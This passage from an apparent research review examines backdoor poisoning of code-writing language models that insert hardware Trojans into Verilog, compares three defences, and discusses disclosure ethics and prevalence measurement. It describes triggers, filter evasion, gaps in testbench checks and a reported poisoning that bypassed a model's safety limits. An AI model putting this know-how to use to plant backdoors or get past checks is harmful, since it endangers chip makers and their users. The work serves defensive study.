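The third row matters most for hardware. Paraphrasing worked fairly well against triggers that are easy to separate from the request, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded when the trigger was part of the request's natural wording. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it can replace the trigger with a synonym, and the model may respond to that too. Semantic Consensus Decoding avoids this problem by leaving out the whole category of text that contains the trigger.

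The defence also worked when Yang, Hu and colleagues changed the poisoning rate in the Qwen model. Without it, the average ASR rose from 46 per cent with 1 per cent of the data poisoned to 97 per cent with 10 per cent poisoned. The defence kept the ASR between 1.5 and 4.7 per cent. It also kept the ASR below 10 per cent in models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

β is easier to choose than the settings for some other defences. A value of 0.5 stopped every attack on DeepSeek-Coder but left an average ASR of 88 per cent on CodeLlama, so a defender who did not know the trigger could easily choose too low a value. However, a value of 2.5 reduced the average to less than 1 per cent for all three models on VerilogEval and had little effect on Pass@1, so a cautious defender can choose a high value.

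Yang, Hu and colleagues report that Pass@1 stayed level or improved with the defence, by as much as 8.9 percentage points for CodeLlama, but this is weaker evidence about code quality than it appears. CodeLlama's gain probably comes from comparing different sets of tasks. Two of its three scores with the defence do not correspond to any whole number of tasks out of VerilogEval's 156, but they fit totals of 132 and 84. The changes for the other two models are small enough to be due to chance. All these scores come from prompts that contained triggers, so they do not measure the defence's effect on ordinary requests.

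Its effect on ordinary requests depends on how well the small model recognises functional requirements. Two engineers checked the model's extractions from 100 specifications and judged 80 complete, 17 partial and 3 failed. The failures included cases where a word such as "efficient" might be a real constraint on the circuit. Yang, Hu and colleagues warn that industrial specifications may differ considerably from the ones they used, for example because companies have their own terms and conventions.

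The defender must be able to read all the next-token scores and change how the model chooses the next token, but does not need the training data or any way to retrain the model. Companies that run their own models can therefore use the defence, but customers of an online service that returns only finished code cannot.

### Filtering the training data

SafeTune is for developers who have the training data and want to clean it before fine-tuning. It checks both the written request and the Verilog code in each example, because either could reveal the poison.

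SafeTune converts the code in each example into a graph of how data moves through the circuit. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that the circuit contains a Trojan, and SafeTune discards the example if the estimate exceeds a threshold. SafeTune also generates several paraphrases of each request and keeps the one that a second model scores as least risky. When the fine-tuned model is in use, another language model rewrites each user's prompt to remove wording that might act as a trigger.

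Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues started with 70 known hardware Trojans in five kinds of circuit and used ChatGPT to expand them into 2,500 samples. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples and tested them with 125 prompts. The ASRs were:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtering the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewriting prompts in use | 37% | 40% |
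| Both | 33% | 37% |

Filtering alone achieved almost nothing, even though the filter had learned to recognise Trojans from variations on the same 70 designs as the poison in the fine-tuning data. The filter may have missed some of the poison, and the remainder may have been enough to implant the backdoor. That would fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. This explanation is hard to check because Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues do not state how much of the data was poisoned or how much of the poison the filter removed.

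Rewriting the prompts accounted for most of the fall in ASR, and it is unclear how much filtering added. The separate results for the five kinds of circuit suggest that rewriting alone left an average ASR of about 41 per cent in the Qwen model, not 37, which would mean that filtering contributed eight points instead of four. But each kind of circuit had only about 25 test prompts, and for the RSA encryption circuit, the ASR was higher with both defences (28 per cent) than with rewriting alone (12 per cent).

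Neither defence had much effect on some attacks. In the Qwen model, using both reduced the attack success rate from 96 to 16 per cent for Trojans in a memory circuit, but only from 80 to 72 per cent for those in a small processor. Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues suggest that broader patterns of meaning, rather than exact words, may activate some of the backdoors.

SafeTune had little apparent effect on clean performance. The Qwen model's VerilogEval scores were identical with and without filtering, whether it had one, five or ten attempts at each task, which is surprising because the two versions were fine-tuned on different data. There is also no separate score for ordinary prompts that had been rewritten, although rewriting is the part of SafeTune most likely to change what an engineer asked for.

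### Retraining under a trusted teacher

RTLGuard is for a company that has received a finished model and suspects it contains a backdoor. The company needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted specifications with matching Verilog code, but not the original training data, the poisoned examples or the trigger.

The company first fine-tunes a clean model, called the teacher, on the trusted examples. In the tests, teachers had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and learned from 5,000 examples. The suspicious model, called the student, then trains on trusted examples with three goals:

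L_total = L_code + 0.9 × L_output + 0.03 × L_internal

L_code is low when the student predicts the correct Verilog. L_output measures how far its probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. L_internal compares the hidden states of the two models:

L_internal = average over tokens of ‖h_student − W h_teacher‖²

The table W, learned during training, converts the teacher's hidden states to the student's size, so a small teacher can correct a larger student or one with a different design. The method changes only an adapter, and the company can discard the teacher afterwards.

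Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali planted backdoors in four models and tested them with 100 prompts. These are the results with the best teacher they tried for each model:

| Suspicious model | Teacher size (parameters) | ASR before and after | Pass@1, original model | Pass@1, poisoned | Pass@1, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 billion | 91% → 16% | 32.1% | 19.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3 billion | 94% → 18% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
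| CodeV-R1 | 3 billion | 68% → 16% | 57.1% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3 billion | 93% → 18% | 35.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% |

Three of the repaired models wrote better Verilog than the originals, which suggests that they learned something new from the trusted examples. CodeV-R1, which already specialised in Verilog before the poisoning, lost almost half its Pass@1 and recovered very little of it, so a company that chose it for that skill would have lost most of the advantage.

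Much of the benefit came from ordinary training on clean examples, which alone reduced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ASR from 91 to 30 per cent. Matching the teacher's outputs brought it down to 19 per cent, and matching its hidden states brought it down to 16 per cent. The two adapted general methods left it at 22 and 24 per cent. With only 100 prompts, the differences between 16, 19 and 22 per cent could be due to chance, but all these methods almost certainly reduced the ASR.

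The best result for this model also required a teacher of the same size. A company with a trusted 7-billion-parameter model trained on Verilog could use that model instead of repairing the suspicious one. RTLGuard is more useful when the teacher is much smaller than the student, as with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But a smaller teacher may remove less of the backdoor. When the teacher for the 7-billion-parameter model had 1.5 billion parameters, the ASR after repair was 32 per cent.

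The attack in these tests was also easy to notice. Of the 10,000 examples used to poison each model, 8,000 contained Trojans, and the poisoned models did so badly on ordinary tasks that a customer might have rejected them without suspecting a backdoor. The tests don't show how well RTLGuard would work against a subtler backdoor, which might be easier to remove because less malicious training went into it, or harder because it is less closely linked to visible damage.

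### What the three results have in common

The three defences reduced ASRs to about 2, 33 and 16 per cent, but this does not show that the first is the best. The tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Semantic Consensus Decoding | SafeTune | RTLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the model writes | Before fine-tuning and in use | After training |
| What the defender needs | Control over how the model chooses tokens | Training data and control of prompts | Weights, trusted examples |
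| Share of data poisoned | 5% (also 1, 2 and 10%) | Not stated | 80% |
| Prompts in the main test | 156 | 125 | 100 |
| How researchers judged success | Search for a known pattern | Not stated | Another language model |
| Main reduction in ASR | 89% → 2% | 94% → 33% | 91% → 16% |

Yang, Hu and colleagues trained their models to add the same small hidden Trojan to every circuit, so a program could reliably recognise it by its pattern. They acknowledge that this program might miss other forms of Trojan. If a defence caused a model to produce a slightly different Trojan, the test could wrongly count the defence as successful.

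The tests of RTLGuard used varied Trojans, and a 32-billion-parameter language model decided whether each answer contained one. This task is more realistic but harder to judge. Most of the Trojans that survived the repair were of a kind that changes what a circuit does, as ordinary mistakes also do. Even the best repaired model failed more than half of the VerilogEval tasks, so the judge was assessing a great deal of faulty code that may have contained no Trojan. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali inspected all the remaining Trojans in one setting, along with some answers labelled clean, and agreed with the judge more than 90 per cent of the time, and a second model gave the same total as the first. The researchers did not publish an ASR for the unpoisoned models, so it is unclear how much of the final 16 per cent would have appeared without poisoning.

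For each of the four models, RTLGuard reports the same ASR before repair on both sets of test prompts, which is very unlikely if the team measured them separately. The ASRs after repair differ somewhat between the two sets, as one would expect.

All three teams used VerilogEval to check that their models still wrote good code. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study which found that nearly all of the benchmark's tasks may have appeared in the training data of most commercial models. The extent is uncertain because detection methods give different results. When Wang and colleagues tested a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, one method marked 94 per cent of the tasks as contaminated and another marked 70 per cent. If a model has memorised the answers, its Pass@1 score could stay high even after an attack or a repair has damaged its ability to design new circuits.

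No team tested its defence against an adaptive attack. Yang, Hu and colleagues accept that some triggers might survive their method, but expect practical difficulties to limit such attacks. They also tested an extreme precaution, in which the model is given only the names of the circuit's inputs and outputs, without the written specification. This stopped every attack but cut the Qwen model's Pass@1 from 46 to 17 per cent, because circuits with the same inputs and outputs can do completely different things.

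These defences probably make the published attacks much less effective, and a company could use more than one because they act at different stages. Nobody knows how well they would work against an attacker who had read the papers.

### What later checks can still catch

A Trojan that gets past these defences can still be caught later in the design process. For safety-critical chips, Yang, Hu and colleagues recommend using testbenches, formal verification and hardware Trojan detection after applying their method.

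Testbenches are the weakest of these checks, as their own results show. When they attacked the Qwen model in the style of RTL-Breaker, 93.6 per cent of its answers to VerilogEval contained the Trojan and 46.2 per cent passed every test, so at least 39.8 per cent must have contained the Trojan and still passed. A clean model passed 41.7 per cent of the tasks, so the testbenches gave no sign of the attack.

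Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sample inputs. One form, equivalence checking, tries to prove that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every possible input. If engineers have a trusted description, this can reveal a Trojan that changes the output under even the rarest condition. Another form proves that a circuit always has a stated property, such as that a secret key never influences a public output. These proofs can be very slow for large circuits, and engineers have to think of the right properties first. They may also have no trusted description to compare with, since they asked the model to write code that did not yet exist.

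Different flaws therefore call for different checks:

| Effect of the malicious code | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Wrong output on common inputs | Testbench |
| Wrong output under a rare condition | Equivalence checking against a trusted description |
| Correct output, but a slower or larger circuit | Comparison of speed and size with the design's targets |
| Correct output, but information leaks | Proof of a security property, Trojan detector or expert review |

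Automatic Trojan detectors look promising but share some of the weaknesses of backdoor detectors. Knechtel and colleagues describe one, TrojanLoC, that reads Verilog directly and achieved an F1 score of 99 per cent, a measure that combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that are real. They also describe a system that repeatedly redesigned Trojans in response to a different detector's scores, and 83 per cent of its Trojans escaped detection. It is not clear how well TrojanLoC would withstand the same kind of repeated redesign. A detector can still help if attackers cannot test their Trojans against it, and they may have to prepare poisoned training data long before anyone chooses the detector.

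Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues note that research on hardware Trojans has traditionally focused on inspecting finished chips. Inspectors can photograph a chip's layers and compare them with its design files, which works well for finding changes made secretly at the factory. It would not expose a Trojan written by a backdoored model, because the design files already contain the Trojan. Electrical tests might still reveal it if they happen to activate it or if the extra circuitry uses noticeable power, but by then the company has already paid to make the chip.

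## Why do defences lag, and is the imbalance a fault?

The first defence aimed specifically at backdoors in models that write hardware code came about 15 months after the first such attack. Zhang gives six likely reasons why defences in AI security tend to lag. Attack papers need less novelty, face a lower standard of proof and make more appealing stories. Defences soon go out of date, cost more to put into practice, and often stay secret inside companies. Zhang illustrates these reasons with examples from other subjects, such as privacy attacks, so they need checking against the research on backdoors. If conferences and funders reward the wrong work, they could correct that, but changing the rewards would not remove any lag that exists because defence is inherently hard.

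### The burden of proof

A defence has to stop every attack in its class, while an attack has to work only once. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) traces this difference to logic, not to the habits of researchers. Observing a failure can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. This also limits which mistakes can be corrected. One successful attack refutes the claim that a set of precautions is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, because a system without it may be insecure even if nobody has broken it yet.

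Backdoors in language models pose further practical difficulties. Rando and colleagues checked six areas of research on attacks against these models for seven difficulties, such as defining success, limiting what the attacker can do and finding the strongest attack. Poisoning and backdoors was the only area with all seven. Jailbreak research had six, because it does not depend on knowing exactly what is in the training data. That data has no clear boundaries, since the same text may appear many times in slightly different forms, and developers rarely publish it. For language models in general, Rando and colleagues see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations".

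The evidence that reviewers demand more from defences is weaker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences that leading AI conferences had accepted, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) broke a defence that a leading security conference had accepted despite a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line of that code reduced the defended model's accuracy under attack to zero. These cases concern image classifiers, but they suggest that many defences face their hardest test only after publication. A researcher who expects others to break a defence within a year may well prefer to write an attack paper.

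### Are attacks tested under easier conditions?

If researchers test attacks under unrealistically favourable conditions, threats look worse and defences look further behind than they are. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions in published attacks with answers from 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Of 32 backdoor papers, mostly about images, 20 described attacks that altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. Fewer than 11 per cent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 30 per cent used no public data, and another 20 per cent used it for less than a tenth of their data.

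The same survey found a risk that the papers had neglected. Almost half of the respondents (48 per cent) fine-tuned models from third parties, but only 12 of the 32 papers studied that situation. Researchers had overestimated attackers who poison data and had paid less attention to dishonest suppliers of models.

Research on language models has since moved towards smaller amounts of poisoned data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly assumed a poisoning rate of 5 per cent or less, which fits an outsider who has to avoid notice. A malicious supplier has no such limit and could poison the entire dataset, so a defence that passes the usual tests may fail against a supplier.

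Unrealistic tests are a bigger problem in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated published poisoning attacks under more practical conditions. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became less effective or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Earlier studies had often assumed that a fixed number of attackers took part in every round of training. If a server instead picks 10 of 100 devices at random for each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four malicious devices in 99 per cent of rounds.

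Favourable conditions explain less of the apparent lag in the best-known recent results on language-model backdoors than in federated learning. Souly's team poisoned only a tiny share of the training text, and the backdoors that Hu's team planted could survive further training on clean data. However, counting an attack as successful if just one of 32 answers succeeds does make it look stronger.

### Novelty, surprise and short-lived defences

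Zhang argues that attack researchers can easily find something new because every new model is a new target. For example, studies of whether a particular text was in a model's training data surged after the release of the GPT models, and many used weak methods. RTL-Breaker fits this explanation, since researchers had already poisoned models that write ordinary software and RTL-Breaker extended this to hardware code. However, the hardware defences were new in much the same way. SALAD applied machine unlearning to hardware code, and RTLGuard applied training under a trusted teacher. A new target can therefore make either kind of paper novel, but researchers who propose a defence still have to show how far it works.

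A trusted system that fails unexpectedly also makes a clearer story than protection that improves gradually. Zhang adds that a defence against one threat can weaken protection against another, which gives reviewers more to object to. This is plausible, but Zhang has no figures on how often conferences reject attack and defence papers. Counts of published papers cannot show whether reviewers reject defence papers or researchers write fewer of them.

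Attack papers outnumber defence papers by a much wider margin at security conferences than at AI conferences. This is the best available evidence that publishing norms affect the imbalance, because the margins would probably be similar if the difficulty of defence were the only cause. But researchers also send different subjects to different conferences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reviewers' preferences.

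Researchers' personal taste also has some influence. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he attacks systems mainly because it is fun, and describes a defence as a puzzle to be solved. He also reports co-writing more attacks on defences for image classifiers than everyone else in the field combined. Apparently, a field can produce many attack papers even when very few people try to break its defences.

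This matters for the idea of an arms race, in which researchers break each defence and then have to defend against the stronger attacks that result. Grosse and colleagues describe backdoor research as an arms race. Zhang thinks the arms race lowers the standing of defence papers, because readers see a defence as a temporary repair and a newly discovered weakness as a lasting insight. But some backdoor defences failed against attacks that researchers already knew about when they designed the defences. BEEAR and CROW, for example, hardly worked against clean-label poisoning. More varied tests before publication could have revealed the problem.

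### Cost, adoption and secrecy

Preventing an attack can take far more resources than carrying it out. Zhang gives the example of extracting a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it. Researchers can do this with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing it may require a new chip design.

Backdoors in language models fit this pattern less closely, because many of the defences, such as CROW and LoRA-Patch, take little computing power to run. Testing whether a defence works takes more, because it requires many poisoned models. Attack researchers face similar demands, and Anthropic attributes the small scale of earlier poisoning studies to the computing power that pretraining requires.

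AI may make some of this testing easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 per cent of them and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent. Newer models can probably do better, although testing a backdoor defence still requires training models to test it on.

Even a tested defence may go unused. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning, of which only three offer a method for combining updates that is meant to withstand malicious participants. They blame the complexity of the defences, their computing costs and the extra infrastructure they need. Grosse and colleagues describe the decision in economic terms. A company will adopt a defence only if:

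cost of the defence < probability of an attack × loss from the attack

Suppose a backdoor would cause $10 million of damage and a company puts the chance of one at 1 in 10,000. By this rule, the company should spend less than $1,000 on prevention, even if the defence works perfectly. A chip company could lose much more, but its managers would have to guess the probability because there is no confirmed case of a backdoor in use.

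Secrecy mostly makes defences look scarcer than they are, but it also slows research. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update their models without notice and surround them with other safeguards, so outside researchers often cannot tell which version they tested or which safeguard stopped an attack.

Conferences, funders and companies could change part of this by giving more credit for testing defences, paying for larger experiments and publishing more about the protections that companies use. They cannot change the logic that Herley describes or reduce the number of ways in which someone could poison a language model. Backdoors have all seven difficulties that Rando and colleagues list, so defences would probably lag somewhat under any system of rewards. Zhang asks only for better incentives to work on defence, not for equal numbers of attack and defence papers.

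### The case for an attack-heavy literature

One argument for more attack papers is that researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them. The hardware defences support this. Two of the four teams used material from RTL-Breaker directly, and the other two tested their methods against the same general threat, a model fine-tuned on poisoned hardware code. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people feared. Zhang cites a study that found certain attacks on private training data weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

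Zhang replies that many threats are now well mapped. If the imbalance were a feature of early exploration, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but for years it widened. This reply is only partly convincing, because new kinds of model kept appearing during those years, so researchers had new threats to map even as older ones became familiar.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims about security should develop through counterexamples. It draws on Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting theories, and Imre Lakatos, who described mathematics as a sequence of proofs and refutations. In this view, an attack paper refutes the claims made for a defence, much as a failed prediction refutes a scientific theory.

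A counterexample is useful only if it refutes a claim somebody has made. Nobody now claims that an undefended language model resists poisoning, so another successful attack on one adds little unless it changes the threat model. Researchers learn much more from successful attacks on proposed defences. None of the teams that proposed hardware defences tried an adaptive attack, so this small field most lacks research on attacking its own defences.

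Another objection to calling for more defence papers is that plenty of defences already exist and the difficulty is putting them to use. Federated learning platforms seem to support this, since most of their developers have ignored years of published work. Zhang accepts that engineering and maintenance may be the bottleneck in some areas, but argues that private fixes do not give the field a shared understanding of what works. For language-model backdoors, a simpler reply is that companies have good reason not to adopt a defence that works against only one kind of poisoning, or one whose settings they cannot choose without already knowing the trigger. Better engineering would help with lightweight repairs and filters, but it would not make them reliable against unfamiliar backdoors.

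Weak defences can also do harm. Carlini's example is Glaze, a tool artists use to alter their pictures before publishing them, so that models trained on the pictures work badly. Anyone can download the altered pictures and wait for someone to break the protection, and a better version of the tool cannot protect pictures already public. Similarly, if a company relies on a faulty backdoor defence for its chips and reduces its other checks, a Trojan may reach production, and improving the defence later will not remove it.

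This is a reason to write defence papers more carefully, not to write fewer. In an earlier post, Carlini asked for modest improvements done well rather than sweeping claims that turn out to be wrong. A filter accurately described as catching only rare-word triggers gives a company little false confidence, because the company knows what it still has to check.

### Does publishing attacks help defenders or attackers?

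The debate about publishing dangerous AI research became prominent in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics argued that secrecy would not stop attackers and that defenders needed the model to prepare. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) observed that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers usually warn a program's maker about a flaw, then publish it after a short delay. Shevlane and Dafoe asked what makes this practice work and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

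Publication helps attackers only if they would not have found the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, so it most helps those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, enough people then work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can spread at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions because programmers can often write a complete fix in weeks and send it to users automatically.

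A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of the fix. Let T₀ be the time until users have protection if the researchers stay silent, and T₁ the time if they publish. Let r be the factor by which publication raises the rate of attacks. If each rate is steady until the fix arrives, publishing reduces the total number of attacks when:

r × T₁ < T₀

Suppose defenders would need 36 months to find and fix a weakness by themselves. If publishing the weakness leads to a fix within one month, publication reduces the total number of attacks unless it makes them more than 36 times as frequent. If the fix takes 24 months, publication is harmful if it makes attacks more than 50 per cent more frequent.

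Backdoors meet the conditions less well than software flaws do:

| Condition | Typical software flaw | Backdoor in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would learn of it anyway | Likely, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Likely for basic poisoning; less so for results from costly experiments |
| Attackers can use the knowledge | Often, especially with published code | Only with access to training data or to a model that others will use |
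| An effective fix exists | Usually | Only for some kinds of backdoor |
| The fix spreads quickly | Often, through automatic updates | Slowly, because copies and adapted versions stay in use |

The first two rows suggest that publishing a basic attack gives attackers only limited help. The last two suggest that defenders may not gain much either, since a repaired model doesn't protect anyone who keeps running the old one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced the use of models that already had public security warnings and found a gap between those warnings and how developers build models into their applications.

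Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good in a significant share of AI research. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason does not apply to backdoors, which are weaknesses in the AI system itself. Their example of master keys is closer to the problem with chips. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

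When Anthropic announced in October 2025 that 250 documents could plant a backdoor, it acknowledged that the news might encourage attackers. But it called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to choose their poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argued that attackers mainly struggle to get any documents into the training data, so knowing the exact number needed helps them less.

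The argument about timing is sound for developers who hold the training data and can apply new checks to old examples, but weaker for a company that downloads a finished model without the data. Attackers can also study public defences before they prepare poisoned data. Shevlane and Dafoe warn of this problem with detectors for AI-written text. When researchers used a detector to filter a model's output, the text that passed was harder to detect.

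*Pick Your Poison* (2026) gives a further argument for publishing attacks. Researchers test many defences against poisoned examples chosen at random or by simple rules. Such tests can greatly underestimate what a determined attacker could do, so publishing a stronger attack gives defenders a better test. The paper acknowledges that publication could also improve real attacks on services that let customers fine-tune models.

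### When to warn people first

Carlini seems to disagree with Shevlane and Dafoe about publishing weaknesses that nobody can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe think the lack of a fix reduces the benefit of publishing, while Carlini considers it a reason to publish at once, since waiting will not produce a fix and more people will come to rely on the vulnerable system in the meantime. When a fix is possible, Carlini prefers to give the owners time to make it.

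Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can avoid the system once they know about the weakness. As a student, Carlini found a serious flaw in a university's enrolment system and kept it secret for four years. The university would have needed a long time to fix it, and students had no other system to use, so an announcement would have helped only attackers. A company still choosing a code-writing model can act on a warning by picking another supplier or checking the code more thoroughly, but a warning is much less useful to the owner of a finished chip.

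Poisoning also exploits some weaknesses that people can fix and others that they cannot. When Carlini and other researchers found that attackers could cheaply take over images in public datasets, they warned the datasets' owners, who added integrity checks before the researchers published. The checks closed one route into the training data, but models still tend to learn backdoors from poisoned examples, and no single company could have fixed that during a 90-day delay.

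Researchers also disagree about the argument that someone else would have published anyway. Carlini mentions a method for stealing part of a commercial language model, which another team discovered independently and published a week later. Shevlane and Dafoe count discovery by attackers as a reason to publish, but they don't count publication by other researchers. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, because if every team used that argument, nobody would hold anything back.

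The field has no such policy. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for text and image models, found that some researchers release their code, some delay it and some include a statement about responsible disclosure. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 31, the researchers recognised that others could misuse the work, but only eight of the 54 papers reported a specific countermeasure, such as warning the affected company, restricting access or giving defenders targeted advice. Four of the 27 papers that released their code or prompts reported a countermeasure, as did four of the 27 that withheld them.

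Researchers can also publish only part of their work, by describing a result without releasing the code or by sharing the poisoned data only with people who are building defences. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code matters most to less skilled attackers, since experts can often recreate it from the paper. Code also matters most to defenders with less funding. The release of RTL-Breaker's code and data helped two of the hardware defence teams, but nobody knows whether it also helped attackers.

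## What would a balanced research agenda contain?

Zhang wants AI security to reward defence research more, but leaves the choice of measures to later work. Other researchers and some government agencies have made more specific proposals. These proposals, and the failures of existing defences, suggest that the field needs better evidence about existing defences at least as much as it needs new ones. A chip company can choose among many published defences, but can seldom find out how one performs against an unfamiliar kind of backdoor, or how many public models contain backdoors.

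### Programmes and proposals so far

TrojAI, the US programme that tested backdoor detectors on secret models, has ended. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, it began in 2019 as a two-year effort, and the agency later extended it. IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (2023) called for tools to probe language models for weaknesses. The news site ExecutiveGov reported that by 2025 the agency was considering a new round of research on skewed training data, invented answers and leaks of classified information. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues write that the programme seems to be ending too soon, but they expect other efforts at IARPA and DARPA, the US military's research agency, to continue its work.

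DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched one such programme in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes short, university-led projects that will have access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. The initial 15 research challenges covered how to understand AI systems, control them and protect them from attack. A later list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, includes protection against adaptive adversaries and recovery after a compromise. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. The launch announcement gives no budget, and backdoors are only one of many problems the projects could address, so it is unclear how much new money there is for backdoor research.

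*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the US government organise exercises in which experts try to compromise AI developers, publish voluntary security standards through NIST, set up a centre for sharing information about threats, and start new research programmes, including one on detecting tampered models. These proposals concern the most advanced general-purpose models. They would not cover a small model fine-tuned to write Verilog, so an agenda that also protects chip designers has to go further.

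| What is unknown | Work that would help | Who has proposed or begun it | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common backdoors are in public models | Scans of random samples, with published error rates | Scanner developers, so far on small sets of models | A reliable upper limit on the share of models with each kind of backdoor |
| Whether defences survive informed attackers | Independent testing under agreed rules and budgets | Banerjee and Aarne; GovSignals lists it as an AI Forge challenge | A published success rate for attackers at each budget |
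| Whether defences generalise | Shared tests with secret backdoors of several kinds | Reese and colleagues, through TrojAI | Good results on the hardest kind, in models that nobody used for tuning |
| What works in deployment | Industry reports and published negative results | Banerjee and Aarne; Zhang | Figures for alarms, errors and costs in ordinary use |
| Where training data come from | Provenance records and trusted clean datasets | DARPA; Banerjee and Aarne | Outsiders can confirm which data produced a model |
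| Whether generated hardware is safe | Formal verification and inspection after synthesis | Knechtel and colleagues review early tools | A measured share of Trojans that gets past all the checks together |

### Measuring how common backdoors are

Banerjee and Aarne report a case of poisoning outside the laboratory. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety limits. If this is true, one person backdoored a widely used model without access to the company that made it. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm the case, investigators would have to show that the text entered the training data and that a model trained without it behaves differently.

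Even a confirmed case would not show how common backdoors are. For that, researchers would have to scan a random sample of public models and correct the result for the scanner's errors. If q is the share of models that the scanner flags, s the share of backdoored models that it catches and f its false positive rate, the estimated share of models with a backdoor is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a scanner flags 2.1 per cent of a sample of models, catches 95 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. The estimated share of backdoored models is then (0.021 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 11 in 10,000. But if the false positive rate is really 1.9 per cent, the estimate rises to about 21 in 10,000, and if it is 2.1 per cent, the estimate falls to zero. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, researchers would have to test the scanner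 on about 75,000 models that they knew were clean.

Current tests are far smaller. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an initial test on three backdoored and five clean models, in which the scanner flagged clean models as suspicious. A harmless tutorial had also set off an alarm during development. The paper acknowledges that such checks cannot show how many backdoors the scanner would catch or how often it would raise false alarms across public models.

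A survey would be easier if experts could examine every flagged model and rule out false alarms. If the scanner also caught half of all backdoors, and they found none in a random sample of 6,000 adapters, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor. This would be progress, but the limit would apply only to the kinds of backdoor whose detection rate researchers had measured. They would also need a separate sample weighted by downloads, because a backdoor in one popular model could affect more people than backdoors in hundreds of rarely used ones.

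### Agreed rules for informed attackers

People who design defences have little incentive to break them, so independent attackers would provide better evidence of how well the defences withstand adaptive attacks. Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies test whether outsiders can break into AI companies' systems, and that private security firms test whether someone with access can tamper with a model.

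The exercises would start with one or two volunteer companies, and two or three more could join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make participation compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. In the early rounds of the tampering exercises, the attackers would have full access and know the defences. Later rounds would gradually remove these advantages, to show how much protection a developer needs before its staff can detect and block the attacks.

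Banerjee and Aarne recommend running the exercises on copies of the training system, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing. They acknowledge that this is less realistic. They are also unsure how to test attacks on pretraining, since later training might remove the backdoor. If a developer could not remove a backdoor, it might also have to start the run again.

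One proposal for the NIST standards has three levels of protection, based on what an attacker can spend. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, the middle against about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. These budgets cover whole operations, including hacking and recruiting insiders. A test of one backdoor defence needs narrower limits, such as how much data the attackers may poison, how many models they may train and how often they may query the defence.

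With such limits, testers can replace an unprovable claim about every attack with a result they can measure. If S(a, m, d) is the success rate of attack a on model m despite defence d, they can report:

R(B) = the highest S(a, m, d) among the attacks tried at a cost of no more than B

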